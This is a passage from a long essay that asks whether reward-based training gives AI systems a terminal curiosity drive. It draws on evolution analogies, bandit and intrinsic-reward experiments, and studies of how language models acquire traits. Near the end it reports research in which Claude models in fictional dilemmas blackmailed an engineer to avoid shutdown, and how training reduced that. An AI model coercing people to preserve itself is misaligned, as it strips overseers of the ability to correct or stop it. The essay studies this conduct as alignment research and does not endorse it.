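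The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied that this standard would rule out most arguments from historical precedent. He also imagined a history in which civilisation developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. He argued that observing this would surely have made us less worried about AI, so what we did observe must be evidence too. Pope responded that such a history was almost impossible, and that the human case would have turned out as it did whether or not other optimisation processes tended towards sharp left turns.

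Probability theory shows how both could be partly right about curiosity. Let G be the claim that training on results generally turns useful information-seeking into a terminal drive. After we learn that animals are curious, the odds of G change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(animals are curious | G) / P(animals are curious | not G).

Suppose we start with a 20% chance of G, or odds of 1 to 4. We would have expected curious animals with probability 0.9 if G were true and 0.6 if it were false, since selection might have produced curiosity for other reasons. Observing that animals are curious multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the chance of G to about 27%. If animals had turned out not to be curious, it would have fallen to about 6%. Mowshowitz's reasoning is therefore correct here, because if a lack of curiosity would have lowered the chance of G, curiosity must raise it. But the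 evidence is weak, and if both probabilities were 0.9, as Pope's reasoning would suggest, it would not change the chance of G at all.

These probabilities depend on how well we understand the mechanism. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* criticises Pope's account of human history on this point. Animals also pass on information through teaching, imitation, hormones and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. Culture may have mattered more for starting a new kind of search, which found fire, language and trade, than for carrying more information. If we don't know which explanation is right, we can't be sure that the mechanism is absent from AI.

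We poorly understand why curiosity evolved. It may make up for limits that gradient descent can correct directly, such as poor estimates, but it may also have other causes that apply to models. Evolved curiosity is therefore weak evidence for a similar drive in AI, partly because we know so little about why animals are curious.

### Selection as an approximate gradient step

Defenders of the comparison with evolution can point to a mathematical result by Oly Sourbut, who showed that a simplified form of natural selection takes small steps in the direction of the gradient. Treat the genome x as a list of continuous numbers, and let f(x) measure how well an organism with that genome competes. A random mutation m produces a rival with genome x + m. When m is small, the rival's advantage is about m · ∇f, where ∇f is the gradient of f, or the list of its slopes. If the better competitor is more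 likely to win, the mutant replaces the original with probability of about

½ + k(m · ∇f),

where k is positive and measures the strength of selection. The average change in the genome is then

E[m(½ + k m · ∇f)] = k s² ∇f,

where s² is the average squared size of the mutation along any one dimension. The ½ contributes nothing because every mutation is as likely as its opposite. If one genetic change improves f three times as steeply as another, selection will on average move the genome three times as far in that direction.

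The proof assumes that f never changes, that mutations are extremely small and equally likely in every direction, and that the population consists of one or two individuals that do not mix genes. Sourbut also sketched a version for large populations whose members do mix genes. Real selection violates several of these assumptions. For example, an animal's success depends on its rivals, and real mutations are discrete.

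One critic objected that the random noise in ordinary training comes from the examples in each batch, which may always push two parameters in the same direction, while the mutations in Sourbut's model have no such pattern. Sourbut accepted that the proof did not match the noise in ordinary training, but considered the difference unimportant. The critic also argued that the result was almost inevitable, because if a method takes tiny steps and favours no direction of its own, only the gradient can give it one. Nearly any process of gradual improvement would then count as gradient descent.

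The resemblance between selection and gradient descent has limited relevance to curiosity, because selection follows a gradient in the genome, while gradient descent follows one in the parameters that produce a model's behaviour. The success that f measures already includes the effects of everything an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent uses the model's own score. Sourbut acknowledges this difference and compares genomes to the settings or reward function of a learning process, which is close to Byrnes's mapping.

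Evolution and training can also produce different results even if both proceed by small steps. Another critic noted that a mutation alters instructions for building a body, and selection does not limit how many steps of computation the resulting brain takes, provided it doesn't use too much energy. A neural network has to work within a fixed and fairly short sequence of operations, and training strengthens whatever useful computation its data make available. Even if both processes improved at every step, a novelty circuit might be an easy next step for a genome but not for a network, or the reverse.

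### What evolution was selecting for

Sourbut thinks the analogy with evolution supports the modest conclusion that selecting for organisms that achieve X need not produce organisms that want X. If so, developers cannot assume that a model wants a high score, or what the score was meant to measure, just because it scores well.

Kaj Sotala objects to describing fitness as evolution's target. He imagines a breeder selecting for light colour among 100 moths, where one version of a gene makes them lighter and another makes them darker. The breeder chooses all the palest moths, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the darkest. The light version increases from 60% to 67.5% of the gene pool, with each copy leaving 45 copies on average, against 32.5 for the dark version. These figures are the two versions' fitness, but they only measure how strongly the breeder favoured light moths,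 so it would be odd to say that the breeder was breeding for fitness.

Sotala thinks the same is true when birds do the selecting. Evolution favours different traits as conditions change. It gave people desires to have sex, have children and look after them, along with many competing desires, and people still have all of these. Sotala denies that contraception suddenly separated sex from reproduction, because foraging peoples have long limited their families by infanticide. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Sex alone was never enough to produce surviving children, so people must also have wanted to raise them.

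If Sotala is right, curiosity is an example of selection succeeding. Animals that explored did better, and their descendants still explore. By the same reasoning, a model should keep the dispositions its training reinforced, including exploration if training reinforced it. Sotala thinks the human case, if anything, gives some reason to expect that an AI trained consistently towards one goal will keep that goal.

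A critic replied that fitness still describes the target better than colour does, since colour matters to wild moths only because it affects survival and reproduction. The critic also argued that behaviour can change greatly while the drive behind it stays the same, because some drives are so abstract that they hardly specify any actions. The same desire for knowledge that might have led people in ancestral conditions to test which plants were edible can now lead them to launch rockets or try to build a superintelligent AI. This is a good reply for human curiosity. The animal experiments give less support for such an abstract drive, although even a simple liking for novelty can lead to new behaviour when there are new things to look at.

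A January 2026 post, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, accepts the modest conclusion but argues that nothing much stronger follows, partly because better evidence is now available. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, but anyone estimating the casualties of a war already under way should use reports from that war instead. Similarly, researchers can observe how trained models behave in unfamiliar situations, so they need an analogy with evolution much less than they did in 2005.

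The post also argues that evolution produces a body plan shared by a whole species, whereas a training run produces one particular mind. To do what evolution does, a developer would have to determine an AI's goals only by choosing its architecture and training settings, which no developer attempts.

Neither objection defeats the modest conclusion, which requires only that what a system is selected for can differ from what it wants. But the modest conclusion gives little support to either conclusion of the argument from evolved curiosity. A model that doesn't want a high score might not want information or any other useful means either. It might have no terminal drives, or it might want something that merely happened to accompany success.

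### Byrnes's designer

Comparing training to a lifetime of learning does not make a model's goals predictable. Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary designer named Ev, who created humans on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have many descendants. Ev gave them a powerful learning algorithm, then chose their rewards. She made injuries painful and sweet food pleasant, and added a drive to explore because people who knew their surroundings would do better. She tested the design, adjusted it, and left people to themselves.

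Ev, the character in Byrnes's story who gave humans their drives, would be surprised by how people behave now. They explore video-game worlds without leaving the house, they care about ladders, tattoos and the position of Jupiter, and some take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. The story does not depend on blind selection. Byrnes compares Ev to AI developers and suggests that they should expect similar surprises, even if they write every reward themselves.

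*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* points out that modern people each learned from scratch in modern surroundings, with video games among the things that provided reward. They did not learn on the savannah and then move to a city, so video games do not show a failure to generalise from one environment to another in the usual sense. The closest equivalent in AI would be to train a new model with the old reward function on different data.

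Ev misjudged where a drive she had deliberately included would lead. An AI developer who never rewards exploration as such has a different concern, that the model may acquire the drive anyway. Human learning also offers some support for this concern. Pope cites people who grew up with dogs and now want dogs to exist, whatever reward they originally got from them. Pope also expects most people to refuse to press a button that would give them the greatest possible reward but kill someone they loved. They learned to love that person partly through reward, but now value the person more than the reward.

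If a model learns in a similar way, it could come to value looking for information after looking has repeatedly led to reward. The lifetime mapping therefore leaves both the narrow and the wide conclusion open, but it changes the evidence needed to assess them. How often exploration came before reward, how consistently it helped, and what else the model was doing at the time would matter much more than how novelty helped ancestral mammals.

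### What a drive could be without a reward signal

People on both sides can agree that deployment has no close parallel in an animal's life. An animal's reward circuitry works until the animal dies. A deployed model usually has fixed parameters and receives no reward, although its developers may later use records of its work to train another version. Byrnes points out that people learn as they think, so what they learn in the first five seconds of answering a question can be essential in the next five. He compares a person without this continuous learning to an amnesiac. A language model can refer back to what it has read and written during a task, but doing so does not change its parameters.

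A deployed model could have a terminal drive even though it receives no reward. In an animal, reward circuitry influences what the animal chooses now and changes what it will tend to choose later. Dopamine neurons, for example, respond to the prospect of information and also help the brain learn. A deployed model cannot change its later choices by updating its parameters, but reward-like estimates could still influence its current ones. Its network might estimate how informative each option is and favour the more informative ones, regardless of how useful it expects them to be. In Samuelson and Swinkels's rule, this would be a positive y fixed by training. The model would need no reward when the information arrived, and the rule doesn't require it to feel satisfaction.

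The model might instead have a simpler habit, such as always reading another file before acting. Training could have reinforced this habit without producing any general estimate of how informative a file is. We could try to distinguish such a habit from a drive in an animal by withholding the reward and waiting for the habit to fade. This does not work on a model with fixed parameters. The model may stop reading files within a task if they turn out to be useless, but the habit will be just as strong at the start of the next task.

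Fixed parameters also limit how a model's drives can change. People keep acquiring new interests because they keep learning from rewards, which is how an old drive to explore became attached to video games. A deployed model can apply an existing disposition to something new, but it cannot develop a lasting taste for it through reward until someone trains it again.

Even if the model's parameters are fixed, an experimenter could block its usual way of getting useless information and see whether it looks for another.

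## What gradient descent does when exploring pays

If the fourth premise is true of some model, exploring raises its score in training, so gradient descent will strengthen whatever in the network makes it explore. The narrow conclusion requires this to be a curiosity drive. But a network could also explore because it calculates how useful information would be, or because it has a habit of looking in the kinds of situation where looking used to raise its score. The clearest evidence comes from small agents trained by reinforcement learning, most of which start from random parameters and so cannot have copied curiosity from human writing.

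### Three ways to earn the same reward

In the earlier example, a safe box holds 5, a risky box holds 0 or 12, and looking before choosing is worth 2.5. Suppose every training game offers this look and deducts 1 for it. An agent will look if it calculates the value of information, looks first out of habit, or wants badly enough to know what is in the box. All three agents average 7.5 per game, compared with 6 without looking, so the reward doesn't lead gradient descent to favor any of them.

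The agents behave differently when looking is useless, as in a game where the agent has to commit to a box before it can look. The calculating agent then declines to look, while the others look anyway and lose 1. If one game in a thousand is like this, useless looking reduces the average reward by only 0.001 per game, whereas looking gains 1.5 in an ordinary game. Training discourages useless looking only in proportion to that small loss, and not at all if such games never occur. What the network acquires then depends on which mechanism gradient descent reaches most easily.

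### The argument that calculation works better

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to calculate which knowledge is worth seeking. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers the objection that some knowledge turns out to be valuable for reasons nobody could have calculated. For example, someone might dig in an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and find treasure. They answer that the urge to dig already contains a rough estimate of how valuable digging is likely to be. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes people very curious, discoloured ground makes them slightly curious, and nobody wakes up curious about whether their hand is still attached. Evolution tuned these differences because they tended to be useful.

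A mind without the urge could study past cases in which seemingly idle inquiries proved useful, and form the concept of information that turns out to be useful later for non-obvious reasons. It could then decide to investigate squawks always and discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort, and adjust this policy as results came in. It might also avoid some of the mistakes that curiosity leads people to make. People long accepted an angry Thor as a great explanation of lightning, and students today are often bored by the far more useful mathematical explanation.

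Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind that already calculates well would find a liking for discovery as odd as a drug that made people enjoy opening car doors. People open car doors to get into cars. Enjoying it wouldn't help them buy groceries, and some might keep opening and closing the door instead of getting in. Similarly, a chess player who is fond of pawns will probably play worse than one who protects them only when that helps to win.

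These comparisons explain why a capable mind would have no reason to adopt the drive. They explain much less about what gradient descent builds on the way to a capable mind, because gradient descent makes whatever small change improves the score now. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that useful strategies may get mixed into a language model's terminal values. One AI they imagine wants code to use memory elegantly, because that instinct once served a goal the AI has since outgrown. A taste for information could arise the same way, and they don't deny it.

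### The cat that need not play

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, doubts that many AI systems will need to explore much. In a comment on *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Branwen treats curiosity like any other ability, which training produces only if it raises reward. Curiosity raises reward only when there is something new to learn and the learner has a memory, the ability to use what it learns, and a long enough life. Plants can do little with knowledge and are never curious. The young, who have longer to use what they learn, are more curious than the old.

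Branwen's main example is play. A kitten pounces clumsily on imaginary prey because it must learn to hunt before its life depends on it. It has to learn because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into a kitten, and the genome is too small to hold everything the adult knows. But the makers of a robot cat could copy a trained network into every new body. The network would only have to adjust to small differences between bodies, and networks that have practised in many slightly different simulations can do that in seconds or minutes. If that weren't enough, the robots could pool their experience and train on it.

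Curiosity might be just as unnecessary. A large fleet may run into enough new situations by accident, or learn from video of people doing foolish things. If the fleet has to explore on purpose, the best method may be to give each robot a different theory of the world and let it act on that theory until it succeeds or is destroyed. The fleet would then explore well even though no robot considered other theories.

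The example shows how much of an animal's need to explore arises because nearly everything its parents learned is lost when they die. It applies less well to an agent that meets something new in every task and has to deal with it before being trained again. Copying parameters doesn't give the agent the contents of a file that no copy has opened. Within an afternoon's work, such an agent can meet all of Branwen's conditions for exploration to be worthwhile. But those conditions don't determine why the agent explores. Branwen expects it to explore because it calculates that doing so is useful, not because it values information for its own sake.

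### Networks that explore for reward alone

Experiments on meta-learning, in which training across many tasks yields a model able to learn within each new one, give this expectation some support. The usual task is a "bandit", a row of slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying. Suppose one arm is known to pay 1 on 55% of pulls, while the other's chance could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. With one pull left, the known arm is better, since the unknown one pays 0.5 on average. With two left, it is worth trying the unknown arm first. A success raises its expected payoff to ⅔, so the agent stays with it, and after a failure the agent goes back to the known arm. The expected total is

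0.5 + ½ × ⅔ + ½ × 0.55 ≈ 1.108,

which slightly beats the 1.1 from pulling the known arm twice. A Bayes-optimal agent makes this kind of calculation perfectly, over all the remaining pulls.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained networks with memory on two-armed bandits that changed after every 20 pulls. The networks' only reward was their winnings. After training, they won almost exactly as much as Bayes-optimal agents, and they still behaved sensibly when a game lasted 30 pulls.

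The researchers also examined the networks' memory. For bandits whose arms either give a reward or don't, a Bayes-optimal agent needs to remember only how often each arm has done each. When the researchers translated a network's memory into these counts and applied the Bayes-optimal agent's rule, the resulting performance closely matched the network's. Translating the counts into a network's memory worked less well, probably because the networks also stored irrelevant details, such as the order of wins and losses.

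This is the best evidence that training for reward can produce calculation, but it comes from tasks simple enough to have a known solution. Mikulik and colleagues warn that training may never reach the optimum in harder tasks. None of their bandits let agents give up reward for useless information, either. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) adds that Bayes-optimal agents are indifferent to ambiguity, meaning they act in new situations as if they knew the odds. The researchers had to change the training procedure to get agents that responded to ambiguity. This kind of training evidently doesn't produce a special attraction to the unknown by default.

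*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes an agent that did give up reward for information. It chose among eleven arms, one of which paid little but revealed by its payout which of the other ten was the best. On the first pull, this informative arm paid 0.55 on average and the others 1.4, so choosing it meant giving up an average of 0.85. The trained agent pulled the informative arm once and the best arm from then on.

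Suppose the best arm pays 5 and the other nine pay 1, so a random guess among the ten pays 1.4 on average. With two pulls left, an agent averages 5.55 if it pulls the informative arm first and 3.2 if it starts with an ordinary arm. With one pull left, it averages 0.55 from the informative arm and 1.4 from guessing. The agent in the experiment always had more pulls left when it used the informative arm, so a fixed rule of pulling that arm first would have worked as well as calculating the payoffs. A curiosity drive would also fit the results, since pulling the informative arm again would have told the agent nothing new.

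Gradient descent may produce a habit here. *Learning Not to Learn* (2020) reports that meta-learning sometimes produces a fixed routine that the network applies to every task, instead of an ability to adapt. Which of the two emerges depends partly on the agent's expected lifetime.

### What a score leaves out

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, in effect tested two of Branwen's conditions, repetition and memory. They adapted Llama 3.2, a pretrained language model with three billion parameters, and trained it to estimate the reward from each action. On a three-armed bandit, where 0 is the score of random play and 1 that of an agent that always picks the best arm, the model scored 0.70 when the arms stayed the same for 30 rounds on average. The score fell to 0.51 when the average was ten rounds, 0.33 when it was three and 0.04 when it was one.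 When memory was limited to 64 tokens of past play, the model scored 0.55, and with 32 tokens it did no better than chance.

The pattern was similar in a small maze with holes, where the layout stayed the same for several attempts. The model scored 0.67 with room for 1,024 tokens and 0.12 with room for 256. In one maze that the researchers mapped in detail, it explored widely in its early attempts and later kept to the paths it had found. In some trials, however, it found a goal early by luck and stopped exploring.

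Rentschler and Roberts's experiment confirms that exploring raises the score only when the task repeats and the agent can remember. They also conclude that exploring disappears when either condition is missing, but their scores don't quite establish this. If the arms change after every round, no agent can beat chance, so an agent that kept trying to learn about them would also score about zero. An agent with a short memory might look everywhere and forget what it saw. To find out whether the model still explored when exploring didn't help, one would have to deduct points for it.

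They also trained a version that valued each round only by its own payoff, giving no credit for information that would help in later rounds. On the bandit, it still explored and scored about as well as before. In the maze, its score fell from 0.67 to 0.41. They tentatively suggest that the model's estimates vary in a random-looking way while it has little experience of the arms, so it tries different ones, and that its choices vary less as it learns more. This resembles Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a guess from its beliefs and acts as if the guess were true.

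If they are right, a network can explore without wanting information or calculating its value. A bandit problem described in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) would identify such a network. The problem includes an extra arm that never gives a reward but shows which of the other arms does. An agent that always picks the arm that currently looks most rewarding has no reason to pull the extra arm.

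### When a learner is too weak to calculate

Another commenter on Soares's post thought that a system might need a drive because it cannot calculate the value of information at first. Meta-learning does run into this difficulty. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports that when exploring means giving up early reward to earn more later, leading methods get stuck not exploring at all. According to *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020), training exploration from later rewards can in principle find the best strategy but is hard in practice. Language models have similar trouble. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) notes that ordinary reinforcement learning often leaves them with a fixed policy that explores poorly.

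In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a nine-room maze that gave a reward only for reaching the goal, in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. With an added bonus for surprise, most agents learned to reach it every time.

The commenter is right that a drive can help a weak learner enormously, but the same experiment makes it doubtful that gradient descent would produce one. If the reward is always zero, training has nothing to strengthen. Training therefore did nothing to make the maze agent that most needed curiosity more curious, and the researchers had to build the curiosity in.

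Gradient descent has a better chance of producing a drive when rewards are rare but not absent. Lucky successes would reinforce wandering in general before the network could judge when wandering was worthwhile. This early tendency might not last, however. Mikulik and colleagues followed repeated training runs and found that the networks differed early on but converged on nearly the same Bayes-optimal behaviour. Any crude early strategies had little effect on final behaviour, at least where training lasted long enough and the task was simple.

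### Curiosity written in by programmers

When programmers add a bonus for exploring, they make exploration rewarding for an agent, as the genome does for an animal. Burda and colleagues used a second network to predict the consequences of the agent's actions, and the larger the prediction error, the larger the agent's reward. They tried this in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games, and in most of their experiments gave no other reward.

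Even so, the best version of the bonus led agents to higher scores than random play in about 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, the pattern of bricks becomes harder to predict as the player knocks more of them out with a ball, so the agent earned points as a by-product of seeking unpredictable patterns. It also learned to stay alive, because losing returned it to the start of the game, which it could already predict. Two curious agents playing *Pong* against each other kept up longer and longer rallies until they crashed the game's emulator. In a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, curious agents did worse than random play. The researchers suggest that curiosity worked so well in other games because designers use novelty to guide players through them.

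The noisy television slowed a curious agent's learning in the same nine-room maze. The agent could never learn to predict the next channel, so it kept receiving the bonus.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) measured how much random noise can impair curiosity-driven learning on a grid of 900 squares. Each square on one side showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while those on the other side showed new random pixels at every visit. The agent had 35,000 steps to gather data for a network that was learning the fixed patterns. A network that knows nothing and rates every pixel as 50% likely to be white has an error of √200 × ½ ≈ 7.07. When the agent earned a bonus for prediction error, the network finished at 7.11, having learned nothing about the fixed patterns because the agent spent almost all its time among the random ones. When the agent walked at random, the network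 reached 2.35.

Bhaskara and Wang's remedy is to subtract the error that will remain however much the network learns:

bonus = current error − error that learning cannot remove.

Another network estimates the second term during training. With this bonus, the final error was 1.86, and the agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps on the learnable side. A simpler bonus, which rewarded the improvement from a single learning step, led to an error of 2.94, worse than random walking. How well rewarding learning progress works, as *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also proposes doing, therefore depends a good deal on how one measures progress. The fixed patterns were of no other use to the agent, so even the repaired bonus was a drive to learn whatever can be learned, whether or not it is useful.

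Better training wouldn't necessarily prevent these failures. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a hypothetical machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but then leaves a display switched off. Or it can play with the display, which keeps showing random colours but leaves the question open.

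The agent's first observation is equally unpredictable in both cases. After that, a bonus for surprise rewards the playing agent each time the display changes, by the amount of surprise in one coin toss, while the display never surprises the inspecting agent. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection. The same is true of particular bonuses for rare observations and for influence over what happens next. However, if there are only finitely many possible worlds, a bonus for the total information gained about which world is real always favours the more informative policy. A bonus can therefore be a drive towards information itself, but most popular bonuses are drives towards something that often accompanies information, as in animals.

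In all these systems, the bonus ends with training, leaving a network that has learned to do things that earned the bonus. The network may value surprise in some sense, or it may have many habits, such as hitting the ball back. We can't tell which from its success at the games.

### Letting gradient descent write the bonus

Gradient descent can also design the bonus. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) replaced Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search with a network that produced the agent's reward. In each "lifetime", a new agent with random parameters learned only from this reward. Gradient descent then adjusted the reward network so that later agents would collect more of the real reward over their lives. Only the reward network passed from one lifetime to the next.

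In one experiment, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 attempts. The reward network learned to reward the agent for going to places it hadn't visited. Once the agent found the goal, the network stopped rewarding exploration and rewarded returning to the goal. Two standard bonuses, one for rarely visited places and one for prediction error, kept drawing agents away from a goal they had already found.

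Another experiment used three objects whose values changed from one lifetime to the next. A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led the agent to try A and C once each and then return to the better one, but it discouraged visits to B. The agent began equally uncertain about B and C, since both ranges are 0.5 wide. But B could never be worth more than C, so learning its exact value was useless. The reward seems to have depended more on how useful the information was than on how uncertain the agent was, although C was also worth more than B.

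For the agent, this is a terminal drive, because the agent learned from nothing else. Unusually, though, the drive switches off when exploring stops being useful, because that calculation has moved into the reward function. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a related system that searched for curiosity bonuses and found some that worked across very different tasks. Like Sorg and colleagues, the researchers designed the agent to have a drive and used training to determine what that drive would be.

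Zheng and colleagues also showed when it is worth passing on a learned reward instead of a policy. A network that kept its whole policy from one lifetime to the next did better than agents that started afresh with the learned reward. But when the researchers reversed the movement commands, so that "left" meant right, the inherited policy did badly, while new agents could still learn from the reward. As in the example of the robot cat, skills are the better thing to copy unless the next body works differently, in which case a drive is worth passing on. Developers who train a single network normally keep all its parameters from one update to the next, so gradient descent can store the skills.

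### A payment test for a fixed network

None of these experiments made an agent give up reward to get information that could not help it. Such a test would be easier to run on a network with fixed parameters than on an animal, because the experimenter can restart the same network thousands of times and change one detail at a time.

The two boxes can serve again, with three changes. Their contents stay the same for T rounds, the screen shows how many rounds remain, and the agent receives its winnings only at the end, so it can't learn from playing. Each round is worth 6 without a look and 8.5 with one, so a single look at the start is worth 2.5T. If y is the value that the agent places on looking for its own sake, the highest price it should pay is

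2.5T + y.

The table compares three agents. The first only calculates and has no curiosity drive (y = 0). The second calculates in the same way but has a curiosity drive of y = 1. The third has only learned to press the "look" button at the start of a game.

| Situation | Calculation | Habit | Calculation plus drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rounds left | Pays up to 10 | Looks at any familiar price | Pays up to 11 |
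| One round left | Pays up to 2.5 | Looks at any familiar price | Pays up to 3.5 |
| Choice already locked | Pays nothing | Looks at any familiar price | Pays up to 1 |
| Risky box holds 6 or 12 | Pays nothing | Looks at any familiar price | Pays up to 1 |
| Choice locked, usual button replaced by an unfamiliar one | Pays nothing | Does not look | Pays up to 1 |

Varying the number of rounds, T, shows whether the network calculates the information's value, since only then will the most reward it will give up for the information rise in step with T. The rows in which the information is useless show whether the network gives up reward for any other reason. The unfamiliar button distinguishes a drive from a habit tied to one button, provided the network has first seen what the new button does.

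The experimenter also needs to know exactly what the network gives up reward to get. A button that only flashes random lights would attract a network that seeks unpredictability, as the noisy television does, but not one that seeks information about the boxes. Neither network should give up reward to look into the same box twice.

A network might also give up reward to look because it is confused. If it has never met a locked choice, it may not understand that the choice is locked. One solution is to include locked games in training without deducting reward for looking in them, so that the network can learn what the lock means without being penalized for useless looks. The experimenter starts deducting reward for these looks only after freezing the parameters. If training penalized useless looks, the network might decline them in the test only because training had taught it to.

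A network that overestimates the value of every look by 1 would at first offer the same prices as one with a drive of y = 1, but it should offer less after seeing over many games that late looks never change its winnings. This test works only if the network has a memory and can correct such estimates from experience. The experimenter would have to check that with some other mistaken belief.

Finally, the experimenter could train many networks that differ only in how often they are penalised for useless looks, from never to one game in ten. If networks that were never penalised in training still avoid useless looks when the test penalises them, gradient descent favours calculating what a look is worth, even where the reward doesn't require it. If they accept the penalty, even when they have to look through an unfamiliar button, training has produced a curiosity drive from a reward for results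 alone. The experimenter could then use the other networks to measure how often useless looks must be penalised to remove that drive.

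## What language models show about acquired drives

Language models could get curiosity from a source that evolution and most of the agents in those experiments lacked, which is the writing of people who are already curious. Developers then train the models to act as a particular character, who may be curious. A language model that seems curious may therefore have copied the trait, been taught it, or acquired it because exploring earned reward. Only the last would show that gradient descent can produce curiosity the way natural selection did.

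### Curiosity learned from text

AI assistants often behave as if they were human. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks this happens largely by default. Claude expresses joy after solving a tricky coding problem and distress when it gets stuck. It once told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Claude has no body and couldn't have learned this from experience, so it was presumably writing what a person might write. A model may be doing the same when it writes that a question fascinates it, so such remarks are poor evidence of a curiosity drive.

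Developers also teach character on purpose. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, includes curiosity among the traits Anthropic hopes Claude will have. Anthropic writes that in Claude's character training it mostly tried to teach broad traits, such as liking to see things from many perspectives, and to avoid narrow opinions. A love of learning is also a broad trait, and developers can describe it in training documents without ever rewarding the model for exploring.

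If evolution made people curious and language models copy people, then someone who knew only the evolutionary history could correctly predict that the models would be curious. But the prediction would be right because of the copying, whether or not training resembles selection. Its success would therefore be little evidence about a model that learned from simulated worlds instead of human writing.

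A trait that a model copies from text can still be a terminal drive, because whether a drive is terminal doesn't depend on its origin. But a model could also write well about the joy of discovery without ever giving up anything to discover something. Which is more likely depends on how much the traits a model learns from text affect what it does.

### How far a taught character reaches

The best evidence on acquired drives in language models concerns ethics, not curiosity. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values,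 the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such examples it fell to about 1%.

They matched that result with just 3 million tokens of quite different material, in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

Training models on documents that contained no conversations also helped. A combination of texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, such improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

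If curiosity works the same way, thousands of examples of a model opening one more file might teach it little beyond opening files in similar tasks. A text about why the character loves to learn might have a wider effect. This extrapolates from results about restraint, which may be easier to teach than a new drive. Curiosity produced by either method would be a taught trait, so it would not support the argument from evolved curiosity.

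A taught trait may also belong more to the character a model plays than to the model itself. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training does not cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. A language model's curiosity might also depend on the name it is given, unlike a monkey's interest in new pictures, so an experimenter should test it under several names.

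What a model has read can also change what it learns from the same later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about how they should behave before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. Two models might likewise get the same reward for looking things up, and one might learn that careful workers check their facts while the other learned that finding things out is a pleasure. Rewarding useful exploration may therefore not give every language model the same motive to explore.

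### What reward does to a copied trait

Reinforcement learning changes how often a model does things it already sometimes does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks these changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait. In a simple version for language models, let s be 1 if a response explores and 0 if it does not, and let w be the factor by which an update multiplies that response's probability. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so w averages 1 over the model's old responses. The change in how often the model explores is then

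E[ws] − E[s] = Cov(w, s),

the covariance of w and s, which is positive when exploring responses tend to gain probability. If the model explores in a share p of its responses, and the average factor is w₁ for responses that explore and w₀ for the rest, this comes to

p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀).

Suppose a model explores in 40% of its responses and succeeds in 60% of those and 50% of the others, for an overall success rate of 54%. If an update changes each kind of response in proportion to its success, then w₁ = 0.60/0.54 for responses that explore and w₀ = 0.50/0.54 for those that don't, and exploration rises from 40% to about 44.4%. A model that began by exploring in only 1% of its responses would rise to about 1.2%, and one that never explored would not change.

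Selection can spread exploration among animals only after a mutation has produced some. A language model can have plenty of exploration from the start, because pretraining teaches it to imitate texts in which people explore. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the more general point that the patterns of thought a model ends up with depend partly on how likely they were to begin with. Reward might therefore strengthen curiosity quickly in a language model, even if gradient descent would rarely have produced it from random parameters.

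The Price equation can apply even if exploring does not cause success. Careful responses might tend both to explore and to succeed, for example, with the exploring contributing nothing. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* simulates such a case with a very small model that has a fixed list of possible actions. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the actions, which also had a trait that was merely correlated with that quality. The equation closely tracked the level of the trait for several starting levels and strengths of correlation. A model can evidently acquire more of a trait that was never a useful means to anything. An unwanted trait in a trained model therefore does not automatically support the wide conclusion, that models will want some useful means for its own sake.

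The equation also counts responses and ignores motives, so it cannot separate a curiosity drive from a habit or a calculation.

### Paying for a useless file

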